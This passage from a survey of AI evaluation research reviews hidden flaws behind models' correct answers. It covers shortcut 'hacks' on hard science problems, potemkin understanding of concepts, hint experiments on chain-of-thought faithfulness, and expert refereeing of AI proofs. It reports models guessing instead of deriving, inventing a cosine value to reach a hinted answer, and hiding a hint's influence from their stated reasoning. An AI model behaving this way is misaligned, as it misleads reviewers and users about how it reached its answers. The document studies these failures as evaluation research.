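| Other, such as solving a simpler problem | 6.7% | 18.7% | 14.5% |

In a typical physics case, the model was supposed to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope from the law of elasticity. It did not complete the derivation. Instead, it recalled that the answer is a parabola and added a two-line justification.

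To get expert labels, the team took 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to hard problems in mathematics, chemistry and physics. They shuffled and blinded the solutions and gave each one to a single expert with a PhD in the field, who later reviewed their own labels. The experts called 35.2% of the solutions hacks. The rate was 45.9% in mathematics, 33.0% in chemistry and 26.5% in physics.

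The 35.2% doesn't estimate how often models hack, because the team deliberately included many solutions that an earlier LLM auditor had flagged (107 of the 300) so that the experts would have enough hacks to label. In physics, the auditor flagged only about 13% of the three models' solutions. Experts confirmed 54% of its flags and found hacks in 17% of the solutions it had passed. The estimated rate of hacks in physics is therefore 0.54 × 13% + 0.17 × 87%, or about 22%. Most of that 22% comes from solutions the auditor had passed.

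It took an expert to detect some of the hacks because they looked like careful work. One model wrote that it had exhaustively checked that a number was prime. The auditor accepted this, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number is 23² × 1867.

### From 300 labels to thousands of solutions

Ren and colleagues built a detector to cover more models, using three LLM judges that vote on each solution. It agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the labeled solutions, found 61.2% of the hacks and falsely flagged 17% of the clean solutions. It found 76% of the hacks in mathematics but 44% in chemistry, where spotting a hack often means calculating the masses of rival compounds.

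The detector flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% to competition problems and 37.4% to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. These rates include solutions with wrong answers, even though the definition requires a correct one. The mix of models also makes the rise look larger than it is, because strong models solved the easy problems, while the harder sets include solutions from weaker models such as GPT-4.1. For only the strongest current version from each family, the rates are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%. The rise is still large, and it fits the earlier calculation that the unsound share of correct answers grows as sound solutions get rarer.

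The detector flagged between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of each model's correct answers. GPT-4.1 got only 10.1% of the questions right, so its 44.1% represents few answers. Among newer models, the figure was 11.0% for Kimi K3, 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The voting rule may slightly understate Gemini's rate. Gemini was one of the three judges and couldn't vote on its own solutions, so both remaining judges had to agree before a solution counted as a hack. For a model outside the panel, two votes out of three were enough. However, a separate run with one outside judge and fewer questions gave a similar rate across all of Gemini's solutions (13.4% against 14.1%).

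Ren and colleagues describe all these rates as lower bounds, because on the experts' sample the detector missed 40 hacks and raised only 32 false alarms. But that balance depends on how common hacks are. If a share h of solutions are hacks and the error rates stay the same, the detector flags 0.61h + 0.17(1 − h) of them, which is less than h only when h is above about 30%. If 10% of solutions were hacks, the detector would flag 21%. The error rates do vary, since the detector flagged only 2.2% of the easy solutions in total. The published rates could therefore be too low or too high, especially for the models with the fewest flags.

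### Six consecutive primes

The paper's main worked example is a solution that is arguably not a hack. The problem is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and reasoned that the primes must be close to it. It tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 and multiplied runs of primes until one gave the right product.

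Ren and colleagues argue that this meets all three of their criteria, because the model only verified that its candidate matched the given product. But that check is enough to prove the answer correct. Every whole number above 1 can be written as a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order, so no other six primes can have the same product. For example, suppose the product of three consecutive primes is 2,431. Its cube root is about 13.4, and the nearby primes are 11, 13 and 17. Their product is 2,431, so they must be the answer.

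The thallium solution differs from the prime search because other salts could have met the condition the model checked. By the paper's standard, testing candidates is acceptable when it is a recognized method and the check is conclusive. The prime search's check is conclusive. Whether its method counts as recognized depends on what the question's author wanted to examine, though estimating the root and looking nearby is arguably the natural method. At most, the model bypassed a skill the question was meant to test. Its argument is sound, and a person who needed the factors could rely on them.

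Some of the solutions that the experts and the detector called hacks may therefore be sound arguments. The problem is probably limited, since numerical search and incomplete enumeration account for only 16% of the detector's flags in mathematics, 6% in chemistry and 2% in physics. Many of those searches will also be inconclusive. A guessed formula or a recalled compound usually leaves the answer unsupported.

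### How serious the physics errors were

Yeadon and colleagues made it harder for a model to answer correctly by luck. They kept only the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam that had an exact answer, which excluded multiple-choice questions, and dropped those that tested recall. The 24 hidden flaws they found amount to 16% of the 154 correct answers, and the two load-bearing errors amount to 1.3%.

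In one of the other 22 errors, a model claimed that an object in quantum theory had rank one, then calculated the rank correctly a few steps later and used the right value. Another model misdescribed a wave passing through a slab of material. The mistake changed the wave's phase, but the question asked for its amplitude. A third used the wrong factor in both halves of a calculation. The factor could only be 1 or −1, so the error cancelled when the model multiplied the halves together.

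The violin case involved one of the two errors that an answer depended on. The question listed three properties of the sound and asked in which direction the last one, a resonance frequency, changes. The model instead reasoned about the second, an amplitude. Although multiple-choice questions had been excluded, this part of the answer could only be "up" or "down", so a model can often get it right with incorrect reasoning.

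The agreement figures show which parts of such a review are reliable. In a pilot, six annotators independently read the same 18 solutions. In the main study, the team compared physicists' labels with labels from a debate between two LLMs.

| What they had to judge | Agreement between annotators (pilot) | Agreement between physicists and LLM debate |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the final answer is correct | 93.0% | 95.6% |
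| Whether the solution contains an error | 85.9% | 79.3% |
| Which step is the first false one | 43.4% | 51.4% |

Agreement on the exact step is low but well above the 15.1% that random choices would give. In the pilot, agreement rose to 64.3% when the team also accepted neighboring steps. The pilot annotators also rated each solution's coherence, but 92% of their ratings were the same, so the team dropped the question. Coherence ratings are evidently of very little use for reviewing models that write fluently.

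The hidden flaws were the hardest to settle. The lead author decided the label by adjudication for 16 of those 24 solutions, compared with 26 of the other 213. There were also too few load-bearing errors to estimate their rate precisely. If the true rate were 4%, a sample of 154 would still contain two or fewer such errors about 5% of the time.

In three of the audits, the physicians, the graduate students and the adjudicator of the physics labels had reference answers, which may have made them more lenient. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes to avoid this by having annotators read the reasoning with the answer masked before they judge whether it supports the answer. The plan calls for 2,400 solutions. If 10% had hidden flaws, there would be about 240 cases, ten times as many as in the physics audit.

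### Why the rates differ

| Audit | Answers reviewed | What counts as a flaw | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4V on multiple-choice medical questions | A flaw in the image description, knowledge or reasoning | 35.5% |
| Guo and colleagues | Two models on competition mathematics | Any error or gap | 50.4% |
| Ren and colleagues | Eleven models on hard mathematics, physics and chemistry | A shortcut at the tested step, as flagged by LLM judges | 8.2% to 44.1%, depending on the model |
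| Yeadon and colleagues | Three models on hard physics | Any false statement | 15.6% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | The same solutions | A load-bearing error | 1.3% |

The same solution can be flawed under one definition and acceptable under another. The password solution is flawed under the mathematics and physics audits because it contains false equations, but it isn't a hack, because the model derived the answer properly. The solution that assumed four equal roots fails the mathematics audit and would probably count as a hack, but it might well pass the physics audit, where an unproved but plausible claim doesn't count as false. The search for six primes would pass the physics audit and probably the mathematics one, but it is the standard example of a hack.

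Ren and colleagues also tested whether checking for false steps flags the same solutions as checking for shortcuts. An LLM that checked each step flagged 53.0% of the clean solutions for local slips. It passed 14.7% of the hacks that had correct answers, which is possible because a shortcut such as a numerical search can be free of mistakes.

The results also depend on which models and questions are used. The solutions in MathOlympiadEval come from models of early 2025, while those in the physics audit come from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer versions generally take fewer shortcuts, but not always. When Ren and colleagues had one judge score successive versions of Claude Opus on the same problems, the shortcut rate fell from 50.3% for version 4.5 to 20.4% for 4.7, then rose to 35.2% for 4.8. The medical questions had five options, so random guessing would get a fifth right.

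The results are closer when the audits test similar models on similar problems. In one experiment, Ren and colleagues tested three strong models, two of which also appear in the physics audit. The detector classified 5.2% of these models' correct answers to hard physics problems as hacks, which is between the 1.3% with a load-bearing error and the 15.6% with any error. The question sets differ and the counts are small, but when strong models correctly answer physics problems with exact answers, probably only a few percent of those answers lack a valid argument. The mathematics results don't suggest that the rate would be the same there.

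### Whether the flaws matter

The physics audit is the best evidence that most hidden flaws are harmless, because it is the only one of the four audits that sorted flaws by their effect on the argument. All but two of the flawed solutions still support the answer once the reader ignores or corrects a statement.

Flaws in medical explanations are harder to dismiss, because a description of an image is useful beyond the diagnosis it supports. A doctor who reads that a heart tracing shows a certain rhythm may rely on that finding when choosing a treatment, or enter it in the patient's record. If the model made up the finding, a correct diagnosis makes the mistake harder to notice. The audit of GPT-4V did not record whether flaws could have such consequences, so its 35.5% may include both dangerous inventions and trivial omissions.

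None of the four audits graded human solutions alongside the models', so it is also unclear how people would do by the same standards. Jin and colleagues say they plan to evaluate physicians' explanations. Physicians who choose the right diagnosis may sometimes misdescribe an image too, and a mathematician's rough working would often fail a test that counts every gap.

Shortcuts matter most to someone who uses a score to predict what a model can do. Ren and colleagues tested their effect by forbidding them. They gave each of three models 336 hard problems, first with an ordinary prompt and then with stricter ones. The strictest prompt required the model to name its method in advance, mark each key step as derived or guessed, and say so if it couldn't solve the problem rigorously.

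With the strictest prompt, the models declined to answer 22.5% of the time, and the share of correct answers fell to 33.3%, from 41.5% with the ordinary prompt. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. If the models had been able to derive the answers they had been guessing, that share should have risen. Most of the 8.2-point drop in correct answers came from shortcuts that the models couldn't replace with a derivation, but 3.4 points came from solutions that had been free of shortcuts.

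The result was different for some easier problems from competition mathematics. Prompting the model to prove that its answer was the only possible one raised the share of answers that were correct and free of shortcuts from 51.9% to 56.2%. So a model that takes a shortcut can, at least sometimes, produce a proper derivation when asked.

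## Experiments that probe understanding behind a good answer

The audits examined one solution at a time, so they couldn't reveal a potemkin or an influence left out of the written reasoning. Researchers look for both by changing the question. Some test the same knowledge in another form. Others add a hint and check whether its influence appears in the written reasoning.

### Why an exam for people may not work for a model

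An exam covers only a small part of what a student might need to do with a concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why this is enough for people. There are countless ways to misunderstand a concept in theory, but people fall into only a few of them, and good exam questions catch those few. Three definitions make this precise:

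- An interpretation is a rule that sorts every statement or example relevant to a concept into valid or invalid. Only one interpretation is correct.
- A keystone set is a minimal set of questions that a person can get entirely right only by having the correct interpretation.
- A potemkin is a question that a model gets wrong even though it has answered a whole keystone set correctly. The name comes from Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

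A haiku is a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Suppose that everyone who misunderstands the form either remembers the wrong syllable count or thinks any three short lines will do.

| | The definition "5, 7 and 5" | A poem with 5, 7 and 5 | A poem with 5, 8 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interpretation | Valid | Valid | Invalid |
| Person who remembers 5, 8 and 5 | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |
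| Person who accepts any three short lines | Invalid | Valid | Valid |
| Model with a potemkin | Valid | Valid | Valid |

The definition is a keystone set by itself because both mistaken people get it wrong. The first poem isn't, because the person who accepts any three short lines gets it right. The model in the last row passes the test by defining a haiku correctly, but it still labels a poem that isn't a haiku as one. The test doesn't detect this misunderstanding because no person has it.

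Keystones are therefore a safe test of models only if models have no misunderstandings that people don't have. A high exam score still predicts a high score on similar exam questions, but it may not predict how well the model uses the concept in other work, which is usually what people want to know.

### Defining and using 32 concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that could correctly define a concept could also use it. They chose 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases, such as Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined each concept, judged whether examples fitted it, wrote their own examples under set constraints, and edited examples so that they did or didn't fit.

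GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When it had to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme. When asked whether those words rhymed, it correctly said they didn't.

The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate is based on the share of questions that a model got wrong about concepts it had defined correctly:

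| Task | Potemkin rate | Range across models | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.66 | 27.5% |
| Generating examples | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.62 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.52 | 40% |

The first row, for classification, uses a different scale from the others. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so the team doubled the classification error rate to make a potemkin rate of 1 correspond to guessing. The models made fewer errors in classifying than in generating or editing, although the potemkin rate for classification is higher.

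A model might misuse a concept because it has a consistent but mistaken idea of it, or because its ideas conflict. To tell these apart, the team had models write an example or a non-example of a concept, then judge in a separate query whether what they had written was an example. The incoherence score is the share of mismatches, again doubled, so 0 means there were no mismatches and 1 means there were as many as random guessing would produce. Scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.64. GPT-4o had the highest score, contradicting itself 32% of the time. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04.

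Another automated test began with exam questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. One model correctly answered that two people are third cousins if their great-grandfathers were brothers, but then graded that answer as wrong. The average potemkin rate on this test was 0.62, which means the models graded answers incorrectly 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues consider this rate a lower bound, because a model may also approve its own mistakes.

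However, the two automated tests rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were the most incoherent on the first test, but Claude had the lowest potemkin rate on the second and GPT-4o the third lowest. If both tests measured a general lack of understanding, the rankings should be more alike.

A single definition may also be too easy a keystone. Few teachers would take reciting the quadratic formula as proof that a student understands it. Mancoridis and colleagues concede this, and in a further analysis they also required several correct classifications. Models that met this higher standard did only modestly better on ten more questions. But even a model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

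All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates say little about current ones.

### Consistency tests on newer models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 more recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variations. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variations, the same five averaged 86%. The best was GPT-6.2 Astra with 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

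Occasional slips could explain a drop of this size. If each of four answers independently has a 97% chance of being correct, all four will be correct only about 89% of the time. The top five models could also solve every family when given four tries, so they seem to have the skills but use them unreliably.

Many of the failures probably have little to do with concepts, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The failure rate on easy questions in general is presumably lower than the rate in this study, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had already got it wrong in four tries.

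Some consistency tests don't need an answer key. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) checked whether the probabilities a model gives agree with one another. By the law of total probability, the chance of an event is the average of its chances in each possible situation, weighted by how likely each situation is.

One item is about whether a textile plant will close, given reports from sources that may be careful or careless. There is a 0.258 chance that one of them, the *Gazette*, is careful. The chance that the plant closes is 0.114 if the *Gazette* is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall chance of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. A model that gives the first three numbers but puts the overall chance at 0.4 has contradicted itself. Potash put each question to the model separately, so the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

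GPT-6.1 Sol's and Claude Opus 5.5's answers were inconsistent by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, answers that were inconsistent with the others tended to be less accurate, with an average error 2.2 to 4.8 times that of the consistent answers. A contradiction can therefore be a sign of an unreliable answer even when nobody knows the right one.

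On one item, DeepSeek V4-Pro gave the correct inputs to a calculation but the wrong result. A lab had charged some batteries slowly and others fast. The batteries came from two production lines, and the lab had mostly used slow charging on those from the line where it worked better. Potash asked for the chance that a battery picked at random from the two lines would keep its capacity if the lab charged it slowly. DeepSeek correctly gave the share of batteries from each line and the success rate of slow charging on each, which together imply 60.5%. But when asked directly, it answered 67.4%, the success rate among the batteries that the lab happened to have charged slowly. Anyone who had read only the answers about shares and success rates would have assumed that the model could do the problem. The error was rare, though, and only one other model made a similar one, on the same item.

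A model can also be consistent and wrong. On the scale that Potash used, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers were roughly four times as far from the truth as from one another. This is partly because some items gave the chances only in words such as "usually", which a model can reasonably turn into different numbers.

### Whether people do any better

People also misapply concepts they can define. Potash notes that human probability judgments are famously incoherent. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compares everyday reasoning in people and models, reports low human accuracy on some questions about cause and effect. When participants retook the questions they had missed, their new answers were only moderately consistent with their old ones. Human errors evidently include both slips and stable misunderstandings.

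This weakens the claim by Mancoridis and colleagues that no person would give the combinations of answers they found. They argue from examples that someone who understood the concepts wouldn't make the same mistakes, but they didn't measure how often people make them. Their framework also doesn't allow for slips, so someone who understands haiku perfectly but miscounts the syllables in one poem would count as having the wrong interpretation.

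Without a human comparison, it is unclear how much of the 40% error rate is specific to models. This may not matter much to a reviewer, because a correct definition from these models was weak evidence that they could use the concept, whether or not the same is true of students. An expert who needs to know whether a model can apply a concept has to see the model apply it, preferably in more than one version of the question.

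### Planting a hint

Consistency tests show whether a good answer carries over to related questions. Hint experiments test whether the written reasoning reveals what led to the answer. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, describes a careful version:

1. Ask the model a question, and keep the question if the answer is correct.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
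3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the written reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint's influence.

If a model changes its answer on 40 of 100 questions after seeing a hint and acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40, its acknowledgment rate is 25%. The rate excludes the 60 questions where the answer didn't change. The hint points to a wrong answer so that a model that was right without it has no other obvious reason to switch.

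Early models did badly on such tests. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern even when it led to wrong answers, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models acknowledged hints significantly more often than other models. According to Barez and colleagues, R1 did so 59% of the time in that study, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model. The two figures for R1 differ partly because the studies used different hints.

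*Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with public weights. Their rates of acknowledging hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and the overall rate was 69.7%. These rates depend partly on how acknowledgment is measured, because deciding whether a passage acknowledges a hint takes some judgment. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and found that the choice of method could change the rate by up to 30 percentage points.

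### What a reader of the answer sees

Most of these figures describe a model's full working, but reviewers often see only the answer and a short explanation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compares the working with the visible answer for the same 12 models. The study searched each separately for words related to the hint in 10,506 responses that gave the wrong answer the hint suggested.

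| Where the model mentioned the hint | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the working and the answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Only in the working | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 48 | 0.5% |
| In neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The answer mentioned the hint in 33% of these cases, and either the answer or the written reasoning did in 88%. Models varied widely. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned the hint, although its reasoning did in 93% of cases. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in only 19.6% of cases.

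Where responses mentioned the hint also depended on the type of hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, 58.8% of responses mentioned it in both places. When it was information the model shouldn't have had, such as a leaked answer, 62.7% mentioned it only in the working.

These figures are rough. The search terms included ordinary words such as "pattern", "source" and "consistent", which could easily appear by chance in reasoning thousands of words long. Young also counted every response that matched the wrong hint, including any that the model would have given anyway, so some of the responses that don't mention the hint may not have been influenced by it.

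A reviewer can't assume that a model's explanation mentions everything that influenced its answer. If a doctor asks a model about a case and mentions suspecting gout, and the model answers "gout" with good reasons, that isn't necessarily an independent second opinion, because the doctor's suspicion may have influenced the answer. Asking without mentioning the suspicion would be safer.

### Hints that lead to the right answer

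The hints in these experiments were wrong, so an answer key would catch most of the errors. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) used correct hints. The researchers took questions that a model had answered incorrectly, added "I think the answer is [correct answer], but I'm not sure", and kept the cases in which the model then answered correctly without referring to the hint. The model openly deferred to the hint in only three cases, which they rejected.

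Grading against an answer key would credit the model with solving problems that it had failed without help. The written reasoning might still be sound, since justifying an answer is often easier than finding it, but it might also contain steps that the model adjusted to fit the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". Claude made up a value of 0.8 for a cosine because that value led to 4, and researchers confirmed from its internal computation that it had worked backwards. An expert could have caught this just by calculating the cosine.

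### Unfaithful reasoning without a planted hint

People rarely put misleading hints in their questions on purpose, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning in answers to ordinary questions. Its 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", always have opposite correct answers.

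Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly reasoned that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered no again, this time claiming that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

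Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy had to differ by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions, its answers to similar questions had to lean towards yes or no, and its errors had to lean the same way. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.37%. These models are old, but the low rates for those that reason at length suggest that the problem was already small for this kind of question.

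Changing the order of the names may change which facts a model recalls, so the answer may follow from those facts rather than from a lean towards yes or no. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they think rationalization is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the bias in the models' internal states before the reasoning began.

The argument in the first answer about the river is fine, so a reviewer who saw only that answer would find nothing wrong. An answer key would catch the error in the second answer. Seeing both also warns the reviewer that the model doesn't reliably apply the rule it stated.

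The researchers also found hidden flaws in models' solutions to hard mathematics problems. The models sometimes reached the correct answer through an illogical step and presented the result as proved. When prompted about that step in a separate query, the same model labeled it illogical.

In real conversations, the causes of a model's answer are more varied than planted hints. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent look for odd behavior in responses to real users' prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program that picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2. The program returns a number from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 attempts the model said the range was 2 to 9. The program's two inputs were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake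 only once in 30 attempts.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that good results on hint tests may not carry over to such cases. They cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on tests with planted hints but only 2 points on more general questions.

### Leaving something out is not always misleading

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. Any explanation of a vast computation has to leave things out, and the hint may be one of them. In their own tests on small models, the written reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint changed the answer. They then looked for signs that this reasoning mattered anyway:

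- They replaced the whole text with an ellipsis. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and for one model in as many as 60%.
- They sampled the model's reasoning repeatedly. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for about 90% of questions. With less conspicuous hints, further attempts made little difference to the small models.
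- They took reasoning that the model had written under the influence of a hint it didn't mention, and attached it to the original question without the hint. The hinted answer became more probable.

The second result is less reassuring for someone with only one output to read. A model that mentions the hint in 13% of its attempts has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, but someone who reads a single attempt usually won't see it mentioned.

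The third result is more useful to reviewers because it means the hint can influence the written reasoning even if the reasoning never mentions it. If the hinted answer is wrong, a complete argument for it must contain a false or unsupported step, and an expert can look for that step without knowing there was a hint.

The LLM judge in this study flagged only 31% of the texts that mentioned the hint, and only 36% of the texts it flagged actually mentioned it. These errors nearly cancel out in the total, since the true number of texts mentioning the hint would be about 1.16 times the number flagged (0.36/0.31). But they make the judge's labels for individual texts unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first test, and another in which they made the model unlearn single steps, on texts that contained no words from the hint, and reached the same conclusions.

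### Whether it matters where an argument came from

An argument is valid or invalid regardless of how the model arrived at it. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway inside the model estimated the size of the sum, much as a lookup table would, while others handled the addition more exactly. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school: 6 plus 9 is 15, write 5 and carry the 1. This is an incomplete account of the computation but a sound reason to believe that the sum is 95.

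One proposal sets four conditions for an explanation to be faithful. Its steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the steps must disclose every critical factor, and the reasoning must be sound. An expert can assess soundness by reading the explanation, but testing the other three conditions generally requires experiments on the model.

Faithfulness matters when readers treat a chain of thought as an account of how the model reaches its answers. In a sample of 1,000 papers on chains of thought, Barez and colleagues found that 21.7% relied on this assumption for their methods or safety claims. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did. If a model's stated reasons omit what influenced its answer, they are a poor guide to what it will do with the next patient. Tools that read a model's internal states don't yet solve this problem. Karvonen and colleagues gave three of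 them to an AI agent and asked it to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behavior. The agent did no better than with the transcript alone.

Omissions also matter when a conclusion depends on weighing evidence. Unlike a valid proof, which stays valid whatever else turns out to be true, a case for a diagnosis can consist entirely of true statements and still fail because it leaves out one test result. If something in the prompt has biased a model towards a diagnosis, it may list the findings in favor and omit the rest. A physician reviewing such a case has to check the patient's record for missing findings as well as checking each sentence.

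## Expert refereeing of complete proofs and programs

Because a proof has no final answer to compare with a key, someone has to read the argument.

Programs can be partly checked by automated tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected output, much like checking an answer against a key. If the tests for a leap-year function cover 2023, 2024 and 2025, a function that only checks whether the year is divisible by four will pass them all but be wrong about 2100. Even a function that is right for every year can be a poor addition to a large project, for example if it duplicates existing code. Maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code, therefore read a contribution before accepting it. Referees do the same for proofs, usually without any tests.

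### An informal trial

In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions that had come up in their own mathematical research. Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less that had never been online, so a model couldn't look it up. They posted the proofs encrypted and invited anyone to try the questions before they released the key. They set no formal grading scheme. A question could have several correct proofs or several counterexamples, so a human expert had to assess each attempt.

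According to Harvard FAS, the organizers soon found that some of the solutions were nearly impossible to vet. In some cases they also couldn't tell how much of the work the AI had done and how much came from mathematicians guiding it.

One of the ten questions, from the mathematician Martin Hairer, was whether two probability distributions from quantum field theory assign probability zero to the same events. They do not. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, describe how a model concluded that they do. It assumed that the first distribution assigns probability zero to the same events as a simpler, well-understood one, which is false in three dimensions. The rest of its argument followed correctly from that assumption.

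Banerjee and Bhattacharjee then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs for three of the questions. All eight failed, and they judged that each relied on at least one unjustified claim. The false assumption about Hairer's distributions reappeared in one proof as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The pair confirmed no fabricated citations, so checking the references would not have exposed these faults. Eight proofs by a weak model are little evidence about current systems, but referees found the same kind of unjustified claims in much stronger ones a few months later.

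### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the June 2026 tests themselves. Mathematicians contributed ten new problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. They first gave the problems to several leading models, which had 30 minutes per problem and solved none.

The four systems that took part were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times to break a problem into steps and check the work. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and a harness from UCLA both relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Technical errors stopped ProofCouncil from answering one problem, which left 39 solutions to grade. Timeouts also corrupted parts of the Momus run, so its results probably understate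 what it can do.

Thirty specialists, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days to referee the solutions. The organizers replaced the systems' names with random animal names and gave each solution to two or three referees. Howlett (2026) notes in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Howlett that grading AI solutions is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

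An editorial board turned the referees' recommendations into one decision per solution:

| Decision | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any objections concern style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct, or inadequate citations | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that isn't clearly salvageable | 19 |

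Either of the first two decisions counts as a pass, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed. ProofCouncil passed on six problems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness on five each, and Momus on one. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

### What a pass allows

A passing proof can contain mathematical errors. A revision counted as minor if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to correct the error and would not need to check the correction. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists every referee's recommendation. In 9 of the 17 passing solutions, at least one referee flagged a mathematical error or gap that needed correcting.

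The rules were also lenient about writing and citation. A correct and comprehensible proof could not get a verdict worse than minor revisions, however badly it was presented. The referees agreed that the UCLA harness's solution to a topology problem fell short of publication standards, but it passed because the arguments were correct. ProofCouncil's solution to a geometry problem also passed, even though it followed a published paper by the problem's contributor, line by line in places, without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected a human submission immediately for this.

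One answer that passed was only partial. The problem involved a committee whose members' votes have weights that add up to 1, and each member independently votes yes with probability p. The task was to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, the yes votes have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p.

Suppose three members have equal weights and p = 0.4. One yes vote has a weight of only 0.33, so at least two members must vote yes. The probability of this is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4, so the inequality fails.

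Mathematicians suspect that the inequality holds for every p up to 1/3, but the contributors could prove it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family of fractions that appears to be new. The referees judged this result correct and novel, and recommended minor revisions. They could not have checked it against an answer key, because nobody knows the complete answer.

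### How three proofs failed

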